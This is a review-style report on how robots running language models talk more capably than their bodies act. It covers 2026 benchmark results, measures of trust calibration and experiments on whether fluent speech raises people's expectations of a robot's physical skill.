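# Robots that talk better than they act: language models, limited bodies and user trust

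## What is the gap between how a robot talks and what its body can do?

Talking robots hold spoken conversations with people and also do physical work around them. Many of the newer ones converse using a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Such a robot can discuss a recipe, a tax form or a bereavement like an educated adult. Its embodiment, the physical body through which it senses and acts, can usually do far fewer things, and it succeeds at some of them only occasionally. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how this mismatch affects what people expect the body to do, how much they rely on it, and how they react when it fails.

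A hypothetical home robot is about as high as a kitchen counter and has wheels, a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and one arm with a two-fingered gripper. Its owner asks about train times and a crossword clue and gets good answers. She then asks it to fetch a cup from the shelf, help lift a pan off the stove and hand her her hot tea. The robot agrees to each request in the same warm, assured voice, so she cannot tell from its voice that it will fetch the cup 85 times in 100, lift the pan 30 times in 100 and hand over the tea safely 10 times in 100.

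### How such a robot is built

The conversation runs through a chain of programs that does not involve the robot's arm. Speech recognition turns the owner's words into text. The language model receives that text along with a persona prompt, a standing instruction in which the manufacturer defines the robot's persona. The persona is the character the model presents to the user, including its name, voice, manner and claims about itself. The model writes a reply, and a speech program reads it aloud.

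Moving the arm takes machinery separate from the language model, and engineers can connect the two in more than one way. In the simplest arrangement, they program a set of skills and give the model a list of them. The model starts a skill by writing its name and settings in a form that the robot's software can run. In one very simple set-up in *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), a language model controls a real arm with a plain two-jawed gripper through only four tools, which capture an image of the scene, move the arm, hold and finish.

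Other robots have a learned controller called a vision-language-action model, a second neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind divides the work this way. The Robot Report describes one of Google DeepMind's models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as the robot's "high-level brain", which processes instructions and communicates with people, while a companion model controls the hands and grippers. The work can also be divided at other levels. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies at different levels, from direct motor commands to much more abstract instructions.

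When the owner asks for her tea, the language model receives her request, the persona prompt, the conversation so far and the list of skills. It then writes a line for the loudspeaker and a command for the controller. The robot speaks the line, which is courteous, within moments. To carry out the command, it must find the mug, approach it, grasp it, drive across the room and hand it over, and any of these steps can fail. The model can write the courteous line without any measurement of the gripper, because the line only has to be a plausible continuation of a conversation with an obliging character. Engineers can supply such measurements to tie the model's words to what the robot senses and can do, which they call grounding. Without grounding, the robot's promise about the tea is based only on the persona.

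### Why a better language model helps the talk at once and the body only partly

Suppose the manufacturer gives a robot a better language model. Its answers improve on every subject, because the model's output reaches the owner almost unchanged. The arm still has the same motors, two fingers and camera, and if a separate controller moves it, that hasn't changed either. The new model may choose a more sensible order of steps, but the robot carries out each step as it did before.

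How much a robot gains from planning its steps better depends on why it fails. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested its system on 20 simulated household tasks, each from five starting scenes, and recorded 53 failed episodes. The researchers traced 47 of those failures to manipulation, such as putting objects in the wrong place, dropping them on the way or disturbing the scene in a collision. They traced five to navigation and the positioning of the base, and one to planning, so by this count a perfect planner would have prevented only one failure.

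The gap widens on longer tasks. The controller in the same work succeeded at 80% of short, single-step tasks. If each step of a longer task independently had the same chance of success, the chance of completing H steps in a row would be 0.8 to the power H, which is 64% for two steps, 33% for five and under 4% for fifteen. Real steps are not independent (a robot may get a second try, or an early collision may ruin every later step), so the formula is only a reference point. But the system did worse on tasks of five to fifteen steps than on tasks of two to four. Errors in conversation do not compound this way, because a clumsy sentence rarely prevents the next one.

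However, a better language model does improve what a robot can physically do when the model controls the robot itself, by writing code that moves the joints. Language models have lately become good at this. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model with markedly better spatial reasoning, painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after five iterations. The robotics company XDOF then tested the next version on real two-armed robots, repeating each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report, says average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

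A more capable language model also improves what a robot's body can do, but by amounts that are hard to predict. The best evidence comes from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground publishes an index of robot-control systems in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the average standing on coding tests rose from the 64th to the 84th percentile, and the robot rating rose 70 points, which gives the newer version about one and a half times the odds of outscoring the older one. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose only from the 79th to the 86th percentile, but the robot rating rose 317 points, or about six times the odds. Playground suspects that some laboratories now train their models specifically for robot use, although its public data cannot confirm or rule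 this out. A manufacturer that buys a more capable model can therefore count on better conversation, but has to test the robot's arm to find out how much its control improves.

The gains also vary by task within a single model. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports the October 2026 results of RoboColiseum, a simulated contest. Four leading language models beat dedicated robot controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four fell behind a dedicated controller at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, the language model identified a pot correctly but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. After the researchers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. When the researchers removed feedback on how far each movement had strayed from its target, success at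 following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows the same gap between recognising and doing in a small test of sitting down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon located the seat in seven of eight episodes. In seven it also came within 20 centimetres and attempted to sit, but it never succeeded. Any of these models would correctly explain how to sit on a chair if asked in conversation.

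### What robot bodies could do in late 2026

A robot's true capability is what it can do, stated as a success rate on a named task under named conditions. Recent results make little sense unless the task and conditions are named.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with two three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Thirty of the 61 came from three tasks that it performed perfectly: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could also walk the robot to a goal. But all the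 models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. The 61% overall score would therefore mislead a buyer who wanted a robot to load a dishwasher.

In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), success rates also varied widely across chores that would seem similar to a person. The paper tested six language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, with 180 attempts at each task. The models put cream cheese and butter in a basket in 58% of attempts, turned on a stove and set a coffee pot on it in 33%, and put a bowl in a drawer and closed it in 7%. They failed every attempt at two tasks that involved placing several objects at specified spots.

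Results from physical robots vary just as widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the firm's own tests with robot arms, and the firm is already adding harder tasks. On the hardest tasks of another real-robot test, Playground reports a full completion rate of one in ten for the best language model, with each completed task taking about 30 minutes and 115 dollars' worth of computation. The time matters almost as much as the success rate, because a robot that answers instantly but needs half an hour for a chore is much slower at acting than at talking.

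Robots do best in factories. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new controller, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line required and packed them into the matching containers, with a success rate of 96%. One model kept track of the workflow and another moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind has not published the number of trials or how long each took. The success rate is impressive, but it covers a single job with known parts in known bins.

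Homes are less regular. In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its system in 30 homes that were new to the robot. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. This is a large improvement, but the robots still failed to finish the task in 44% of trials.

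Simpler robots with narrower jobs have done better among the public. In 2025, Schulze and colleagues described a wheeled robot with one arm that carried items and messages through buildings with closed doors and lifts. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that it completed 88.6% of 79 runs in an elderly-care facility and 80% of 40 runs in a university office building. Its success rate differed between the two buildings, which is why descriptions of what a robot can do need to include the conditions as well as the task.

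These numbers will soon be out of date. According to Playground, the odds that the leading system outscores a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace holds for a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of those hardest real-robot tasks. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. Nobody yet knows which pace will hold. Either way, what a robot can do changes with each update, but its owner's idea of what it can do may well stay the same.

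### Trust and trustworthiness

One side of the gap is perceived capability, which is what a user believes the robot can do. Trust grows partly out of that belief. Everyday language blurs trust and trustworthiness, which need to be kept separate. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as something on the human side, shaped by uncertainty, past experience, context and perceived reliability. It treats trustworthiness as a property of the robot in a given setting, meaning how far its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance by users and bystanders.

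Under this definition, skill alone does not make a robot trustworthy. The invented home robot spills or drops nine hot drinks in ten. If it told its owner this and put the mug down on the table, she could safely rely on it for cups and pour her own tea. A more dexterous robot that concealed the one task it did badly could be more dangerous to live with.

Trust in a robot can also change independently of its trustworthiness. A new voice or a friendlier persona may raise an owner's trust without any change to the robot's arm, though only experiments can show whether fluent speech does so. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) say the goal should be "justified trust", meaning confidence in a machine whose actual capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They see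 promise in language models for explaining what a robot is doing, but warn that the explanations can be convincing and wrong.

Overtrust means trusting a robot more than its true capability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that the two errors have different kinds of consequences. Overestimating a robot in the same space can lead to unexpected physical contact. Underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused, and the mistake tends to persist because a person who never asks the robot for a cup never finds out that it can fetch one. A designer should therefore aim to match trust to the robot's true capability, rather than simply to raise or lower it. Researchers call the closeness of this match trust calibration.

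### Measuring the gap

In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished three qualities of a person's trust, which Pagliarani and colleagues apply to robots. *Calibration* is how closely trust matches actual capability. *Resolution* is whether trust varies with the level of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects 60% or 90% of the time. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to the right function, mode and moment. Someone with poor specificity who sees a robot grasp reliably assumes it will also hand things over safely.

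Pagliarani and colleagues propose a signed measure of the gap between what users think a robot can do and what it can actually do. Researchers ask users to estimate one of the robot's limits, such as its success rate on a task, how far it can sense or how much contact it tolerates, then subtract the value measured in tests from that estimate. A positive result is an overestimate and a negative one an underestimate. The question must use the same units as the test, for instance "Out of 100 attempts, how many would succeed?" A score of six out of seven on a general trust questionnaire cannot be used because no test result is in the same units.

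Suppose the owner of the invented robot answers that question for her three requests.

| Task | True success rate | Owner's guess | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cup | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| Lifting a pan | 30% | 80% | +50 points |
| Handing over a hot drink | 10% | 75% | +65 points |

Her calibration is good for the cup but poor for the other tasks, and she overestimates the success rate by 40 points on average. Her resolution is also weak, because her guesses range only from 75 to 90 while the true rates range from 10 to 85. She ranks the tasks correctly, so she has noticed that a hot drink is harder than a cup, but she underestimates how much harder. The problem is probably poor specificity. The robot fetches the cup well, and she has extended her trust to everything else the arm does. The three rates are not enough to prove this. Researchers would have to let her watch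 the robot fetch cups and then see whether her guess about the tea went up.

Another user might guess 100%, 45% and 25%. Each guess is 15 points too high, but the guesses span the same 75 points as the robot's actual success rates, so he only needs to be a little more sceptical about every task. General scepticism would help the owner much less. If she lowered every guess by 40 points, her mean error would fall to zero, but she would expect the cup only half the time and still believe that the hot drink arrived safely in about one case out of three.

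The main reason to report errors task by task is that they can average zero for someone who is wrong about every task. A wary visitor might guess 25% for the cup, 50% for the pan and 50% for the hot drink, with errors of −60, +20 and +40. The mean error is zero. If a study reported only the mean, the visitor would appear perfectly calibrated, yet they will not ask for a cup and might well accept a mug of boiling tea. Pagliarani and colleagues ask researchers to report overestimation and underestimation separately because they have different consequences and remedies. This visitor would benefit from a demonstration with the cup and a warning about the tea.

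The stakes also differ between tasks, which an average of percentages doesn't reflect. Over ten requests for a cup, the owner expects one failure and gets one or two, with some broken crockery. Over ten requests for tea, she expects two or three failures and gets nine, each with hot liquid near her hands. Even if her expectations were off by the same number of percentage points for both tasks, the error about tea would be more serious.

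The true rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of trials. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a tester who stopped there would record a rate of zero. The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis used ten scenes per task, which is enough to distinguish the success rates for the toy piano and the laundry, but too few to distinguish 10% from 20%. The error of +5 points on the cup could easily be due to chance, but the errors of +50 and +65 are too large to explain that way.

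Even accurate guesses don't establish what the owner will do. She may answer "75%" on a questionnaire and still put on an oven glove and reach for the mug before the gripper opens. Her neighbour may answer "20%" and then, distracted by a pleasant conversation, hold out a bare hand. The owner's higher rating suggests that she is the one at risk, but the neighbour's behaviour is riskier. Pagliarani and colleagues point to evidence that stated attitudes and actual reliance can differ in this way, and regard behaviour as more diagnostic. They want researchers to record, in the same sessions as the estimates, how often people intervene or override the robot, avoid it without need, and pull back to protect themselves.

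Measuring behaviour alone would not be enough either. A person who stands back from the robot may have judged its abilities correctly or may dislike its noise, and a researcher can distinguish the two only by asking how often she expects the robot to succeed. With both measurements, the researcher can tell whether the owner has a false belief that a first session on the robot's limits might correct, or an accurate belief that she doesn't act on.

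The robot's success rate and the owner's estimate of it also need to be measured repeatedly, because both the robot and the owner keep changing. An update may raise the robot's success rate with the pan from 30% to 60% while her estimate stays where it was after the first week. A worn gripper may lower its success rate with the cup from 85% while many uneventful mornings make her more confident in it. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, and they criticize the field for relying almost entirely on questionnaires given once, after a brief encounter.

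## Does fluent speech make people expect more of a robot's body?

Hearing a robot talk seems to make people think its body is more capable, but the best estimate of the effect is small, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. That estimate comes from videos more than ten years old, in which a robot spoke a few scripted lines. Researchers have since put language models into robots and asked people about rapport, enjoyment and trust, but apparently not about how well they expected the robot to lift, carry or hand over anything.

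### The kitchen videos

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa ran the most direct test in *Perceived Robot Capability* (2015). They filmed a robot fetching a meal from a kitchen microwave while an actor washed dishes beside it. In half of the videos, the robot drops the meal on the floor and leaves without mentioning it.

The researchers also varied what the robot said. In some videos it made small talk written to carry no information about the task, such as asking the actor whether he had watched game six of the NBA finals. In others it gave warnings, such as telling the actor to be careful because it was about to move backwards. Some videos had both kinds of speech and some had neither. There were eight videos in all.

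The researchers recruited 225 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the 186 who passed attention checks. Each person watched two of the eight videos. For each robot, they rated 14 statements that began "I believe the robot is capable of" and ended with a household job, such as doing laundry, bringing a drink, taking out the trash or looking after a child. The researchers averaged these ratings to measure the robot's perceived physical capability. A second list covered social abilities, such as following a conversation.

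Participants rated robots that spoke 4.74 for physical capability and silent ones 4.35, although the robot's body was the same in every video. When they had to pick the more physically capable of their two robots, they chose the speaking robot 60% of the time. Succeeding at the task rather than dropping the meal raised the physical capability rating by 1.27 points, more than three times as much as speech did. Speech had its largest effect on perceived social capability, which rose from 2.02 to 4.92.

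In a second experiment in the same paper, Cha and colleagues showed people the robot fetching the meal in 2.3 minutes and in half that time. The faster robot scored 4.00 and the slower one 3.66. The researchers concluded that people hardly count speed as capability, but the difference of a third of a point is nearly as large as the effect of giving the robot a few scripted lines. The speed experiment had only 14 participants, too few to show whether speech or speed matters more.

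The speech effect is unlikely to be due to chance, and the reported test statistic implies that it is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The paper's statistics contain two inconsistencies. The analysis reports 378 degrees of freedom, which must be smaller than the number of ratings, but 186 people giving two ratings each supply only 372. The paper also reports a p-value below .001 for the effect of warnings, but its test statistic gives about .008. Neither inconsistency changes the direction of the result.

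Two features of the design could have inflated the effect. Participants compared two videos, and in six of the 28 possible pairings the robots did equally well and differed only in whether they spoke. A participant who noticed this might have guessed that the speech was supposed to matter. A few of the 14 jobs also involve talking, and a robot that speaks would make a better alarm system and perhaps a better childminder. But for those two jobs to account for the whole difference, each of their ratings would have had to rise by about 2.7 points, nearly as much as speech added to social capability. Some of the increase probably came from jobs like laundry, where talking doesn't help.

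The ratings also cannot show that anyone overestimated the robot, because they are not estimates of success rates and nobody tested this robot on jobs like laundry. The study shows only that speech raised the ratings while the body stayed the same. All the participants had just watched the robot succeed or fail. Speech might have more influence on an owner who talks to a new robot before it has lifted anything, because she has no such evidence.

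### Small talk, warnings and the dropped meal

Both kinds of speech raised perceived physical capability on average, but which kind scored higher depended on whether the robot dropped the meal. When the robot succeeded, it scored 5.59 with small talk and 5.18 with warnings. When it dropped the meal, it scored 3.93 with small talk and 4.14 with warnings. Failure therefore lowered the score by 1.66 points with small talk and 1.04 with warnings.

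This reversal is only suggestive. Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction between the type of speech and the robot's success, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Each of the eight videos received fewer than 50 ratings.

Participants' comments make the reversal more believable. Some said that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and people who had heard warnings were less surprised when the robot dropped the meal, even if it had also made small talk. Others said that the robot's chat had led them to expect more than it then delivered. A warning about moving backwards gives no information about grip, yet participants seem to have taken it as a sign that the robot's abilities were modest overall. Several also found the warnings tiresome, which is a drawback of using them.

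The chatty robot may also have scored low because it ignored its mistake. To keep the videos consistent, the researchers never let the robot mention the dropped meal. Participants noticed that it could discuss basketball but ignored the food on the floor, and some thought this was at odds with its humanlike speech. Testing a version in which the robot admits the mistake would separate the effect of ignoring the mistake from the effect of making it. No one rated the robot before the drop, so the study did not measure the adaptation gap, which is the difference between the function a user perceives after an interaction and the function she expected before it.

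### Why the pilot is not a second confirmation

A year earlier, *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (Cha, Dragan and colleagues, 2014) had reported a smaller study with 48 people. Its four videos of the same task combined small talk or silence with success or failure. Speech raised perceived physical capability by 0.58 points, from 4.62 to 5.20, while success raised it by 1.78. With so few people, the speech effect is very uncertain, and the test statistic is compatible with anything from almost zero to 1.1 points.

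The two papers may not amount to a finding and a separate replication, because their samples may overlap. Both give the participants' average age as 32.13 (standard deviation 9.77) and their average familiarity with robots as 2.54 (standard deviation 1.55). Two separate groups would almost never match to the second decimal place on all four figures, so either the samples overlap or the researchers carried the description over from one paper to the other. Until an independent laboratory repeats the experiment, the claim that speech raises expectations of a robot's body rests on one research group and one kitchen task.

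### Good grammar and wrong answers

Cha and colleagues compared speech with silence. Robots that run on language models all speak, nearly always in correct sentences, so it also matters whether speaking well changes how people judge a robot's mistakes. Ali, Green and Iqbal (2024), in *What Am I?*, tested this with 60 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot described an animal, the person guessed the animal from a list, and the robot said whether the guess was right. Half of the participants heard grammatical English and half heard errors typical of learners, such as "What I am?". In each half, the robot either confirmed correct guesses or wrongly rejected them and named another animal.

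After three rounds, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5.

| Robot | Intelligence | Reliability | Expectations met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, right | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| Grammatical, wrong | 3.27 | 3.20 | not significantly above 1.73 |
| Ungrammatical, right | 3.40 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Ungrammatical, wrong | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Every significant difference on these three ratings involved the robot that was both ungrammatical and wrong. Among the robots that gave wrong answers, good grammar raised ratings of intelligence by 1.34 points and reliability by 1.47. Among those that gave right answers, it raised them by 0.67 and 0.14, and neither difference was significant. So fluent speech may improve a robot's ratings most when the robot makes mistakes. A language model is almost always grammatical, so a robot that uses one fits the second row of the table when it errs. People rated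 the robot in that row about as intelligent as one that spoke ungrammatically but answered everything correctly.

Fluency did not help the robot meet people's expectations in the same way. Giving right answers significantly improved how well an ungrammatical robot met expectations, but good grammar made no significant difference when the robot's answers were wrong. Ali and colleagues suggest that competence at the task affects this rating more than fluency does.

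However, competence in this experiment meant naming animals. The robot did no physical work, so participants who called it reliable were judging it as a quiz partner and may have had no opinion about whether it could carry a cup. Some answers are also hard to interpret. With 15 people in each group, the printed average and standard deviation for the reliability of the grammatical, correct robot fit only one set of answers: ten fives, one four and four ones. Four people therefore strongly disagreed that the robot was reliable, even though it had made no errors. They may have read the scale backwards, or thought that a guessing game couldn't show whether a robot was reliable.

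Hesitant speech can make a machine seem more able. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) compared a fluent speech agent with one that hesitated. People rated the two as similarly competent beforehand, but rated the hesitant one as more competent after working with them. A hesitation may suggest that the speaker is thinking, whereas a grammatical error suggests that it doesn't know the language. A manufacturer that adds pauses to make a robot's voice sound natural could therefore also make the robot seem more able.

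### Robots that run on real language models

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people use GPT-3.5 in three forms: a typed chat, a voice from behind a screen, and Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it speaks. Each person did one kind of task with all three, such as haggling over a second-hand item or learning to make a café drink. In interviews, participants said they expected the robot's nonverbal behaviour to be as sophisticated as its conversation. Five of those who made drinks imagined the robot using its arms to demonstrate the steps. One participant complained that although the robot talked so well, its movements seemed random and unconnected to what it was saying.

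Kim and colleagues attribute these expectations to the robot's advanced language and not only to its physical form, but their experiment can't separate the two because all three forms used the same model. Only one had a visible body, which helps explain why people asked for better gestures from that one. Ratings of intelligence and humanlikeness did not differ significantly between the forms. The researchers regret not having a robot without a language model for comparison. Gestures are also a kind of communication, so someone who expects a robot to point at the right bottle may not expect it to lift a pan.

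Physical features such as Pepper's arms and eyes also raise expectations, even when the robot doesn't speak. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) notes that people expect a robot with an arm to point or grasp, and a robot with eyes to see.

*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) includes the comparison that Kim and colleagues lacked. Its robot assistant gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects, using either a language model or a script. Overall usability did not differ significantly. Only perceived confidence was significantly different, at 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script. A single significant result among several questions may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests that a language model makes an assistant seem more assured, but it doesn't show whether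 people also think its arm is better.

*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to the kitchen videos. Fifty-eight people built a structure out of plastic pipes while an industrial robot arm with no face fetched the pieces they asked for. The arm only confirmed requests for half of them, while for the other half it also made small talk written by the language model GPT-4o. It moved in the same pre-programmed way for both groups. All 29 people in the small-talk group replied to the robot, and they reported much more rapport with it. They also took longer to finish, mostly because they spent more time idle. The questionnaire covered rapport, boredom and willingness to work with the robot for longer, but it didn't ask what else people thought the arm could do. Asking that would have repeated Cha and colleagues' test with a real language model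 and with the robot in the room.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 50 people sorted pipe fittings next to a talking robot arm that either said little about itself or told stories of invented experiences. People reported better teamwork with the arm that said less about itself. This study also did not measure physical skill, but its result is a reason not to assume that a richer persona will further improve people's opinion of a robot just because a little conversation does.

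Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, warn that language models can influence what users expect a robot to be able to do. Their experiment compared three versions of a robot waiter whose job was to seat guests and take orders. Reported trust in the robot's performance did not differ significantly between versions, but all three used GPT-4, so the experiment could not test whether a language model changes what users expect. Other research seems to have the same gap. Wang and Xu (2026), who reviewed 86 articles on robots driven by language models, observe that few studies had systematically examined how these models affect people.

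A language model could have a larger or smaller effect than the scripted lines of 2015. A robot's long conversation with its owner is more impressive than one remark about basketball to an actor. But machines that could chat were rare in 2015, and many people now talk every day to chatbots that have no body. They may have learned that a machine's skill at conversation is little evidence of its other abilities.

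### People overestimate silent robots too

Speech is only one influence on what people expect, and probably not the main one. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. For each robot, participants chose which of three tasks it could do: an easy one, a harder one it could also do, and one it could not. People who saw the videos without explanation correctly identified what the robot could do only 27.9% of the time. They correctly judged whether it could repeat the demonstrated task outside a laboratory 46.1% of the time. Nakajima concludes that such videos lead people to overestimate what robots can do.

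Nakajima did not vary speech, so these figures are a baseline. They suggest that people who overrate a talking robot might well have overrated it if it had been silent. In the kitchen videos, the silent robot also scored above the middle of the scale (4.35) on a list of jobs that included child care, although half of its ratings were for videos in which it dropped a meal. Muting a robot would therefore remove only part of the problem.

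### Why talk might change beliefs about the body

In their pilot, Cha and colleagues explain this effect by anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. A robot that chats seems like a person, and almost any person who can chat about basketball can also carry a plate. On this account, speech makes the whole robot seem more human to observers, so they also expect more of its arm.

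Their 2015 paper suggests a different explanation. Household chores look easy because people do them without much thought, while conversation looks like a sign of intelligence, so people expect a robot that can talk to manage chores too. They only have to think the robot is clever, not see it as a person. But chores such as loading a dishwasher have turned out to be harder for robots than conversation.

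In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020) describe a process they call expanded inferences. When people see that a robot has an advanced ability, they assume it also has the simpler abilities that a human would need first. A robot that asks "How are you?" seems able to understand the answer, though it may have no speech recognition. People also assume abilities that usually accompany the first one in humans. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that can tutor a child but cannot tell when the child is choking on a toy. A parent who left the two alone together would be assuming that the robot would notice, as a human tutor would.

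These accounts overlap because the last also takes its expectations from human beings, but an expanded inference needs only a learned link between two abilities. The parent can know that the tutor is a machine and still assume that anything able to teach a child can also notice when a child is in trouble. Malle and colleagues argue that people have practised such inferences on each other many times, and that an explicit list of what a robot can't do will often fail to prevent these inferences. Their chapter bases this argument on earlier research and does not report an experiment on speech and physical skill.

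The existing results only weakly favour one account over another. If people formed a single general impression of how able a robot is, dropping the meal should have lowered its social ratings as well as its physical ones. Cha and colleagues found no significant drop in social ratings in either study, although speech did affect judgements of the body. This counts against a simple halo effect, but not against the idea that people see chores as easy, because they might then treat failure at a chore as weak evidence about intelligence.

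Anthropomorphism does not easily explain Jacka and colleagues' results. Their hesitant agent seemed more competent after use but not noticeably more humanlike, so speech can raise perceived competence in some other way. However, the agent had no body, and the task was a conversation. Ali and colleagues' results fit a general impression of intelligence, since good grammar made a wrong answer look less stupid, but their game involved only verbal abilities.

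Some of what people infer may also be reasonable. A robot that understands a question can probably take a spoken request for a drink, which a robot that can't process speech could not. A robot that warns someone before it reverses may well have sensors that detect people. If the language model also controls the arm, good conversation is weak evidence of a better body. People are mistaken if they draw the same conclusion about a robot whose arm has a separate controller.

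### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by varying what the robot says, how it says it and whether it needs to speak at all.

| Change | If anthropomorphism is at work | If a general impression of intelligence is at work | If people infer specific abilities from specific cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot silently solves a hard puzzle on a screen | Little change | Expectations rise for most chores | Expectations rise only for abilities that go with puzzle-solving in people |
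| The robot chats in a warm, human voice but talks nonsense | Expectations rise | Expectations fall or stay put | Expectations rise for abilities that go with speaking, less for those that go with understanding |
| The robot talks knowledgeably about cooking instead of basketball | Similar rise for all chores | Similar rise for all chores | Largest rise for kitchen work |

The researchers would also need to ask participants how humanlike and how intelligent the robot seemed. If anthropomorphism is the cause, people who found the talking robot more humanlike should also expect more of its arm. That explanation would be doubtful if people expected more of the arm without finding the robot more humanlike.

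*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to measure these expectations. The researchers recruited 112 people online and asked them to judge robots on named household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Participants saw a still picture of the robot and gave their judgement before it moved. They then watched a real attempt, which succeeded or failed with the same probability as in the robot's published tests. Higher success rates made people more confident in the robot, so non-experts do use such numbers sensibly when they have them. The researchers varied the information about performance but not the robot's speech.

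Adding a voice to this design would fill most of the gap. One group would see the still picture in silence, another would hear a scripted voice, and a third would talk with a language model for five minutes. All three would then estimate how many of 100 attempts at each task would succeed, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the known rates. Because participants would not yet have seen the robot move, any difference between the groups would show the effect of the conversation alone. Malle and colleagues caution that people's spontaneous reactions can differ from their stated beliefs, so researchers should also watch some participants work next to the real robot to see whether they act on their estimates.

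A useful study would compare people who use chatbots every day with people who hardly ever do. If fluent speech raises expectations of a robot's body because people have learned to link talking with doing, it should raise them less in daily users, whose years of talking to machines without hands should have weakened that link. The comparison would be imperfect because heavy chatbot users differ from other people in many ways, including how much they like technology. A researcher could get a clearer answer by having half of the participants talk briefly with the same language model on a phone before they meet it in the robot.

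## What happens to trust when the robot fails?

If a robot's talk leads people to expect more of its arm, they may lose more trust in it when the arm fails than they would in a silent robot that failed the same way. This prediction comes from research on the adaptation gap. It is plausible, but the main experiment on it was small and couldn't show that disappointment was the cause. In two other experiments, though, people seemed to hold a mistake against a silent robot more than against a talking one. The results may conflict because the robots made different mistakes and were saying different things at the time.

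### The adaptation gap

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, define the gap as

AG = F_after − F_before

Komatsu and Yamada compare the function a user expects of a robot before dealing with it (F_before) with the function she perceives afterwards (F_after). They use "function" to mean what the robot can do, such as whether it can achieve a given task. They distinguish this from the user's impression of the robot, such as whether it is worth interacting with, and argue that the gap between F_before and F_after changes that impression.

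They predict that most people will be disappointed and stop interacting with the robot when the gap is negative, and that most will keep interacting without disappointment when it is positive. When the gap is zero, people will regard the robot as just an instrument. Their example of a negative gap is a robot that looks very human but has a machine-like voice and halting limbs. A robot with a language model speaks fluently, so only its limbs disappoint people.

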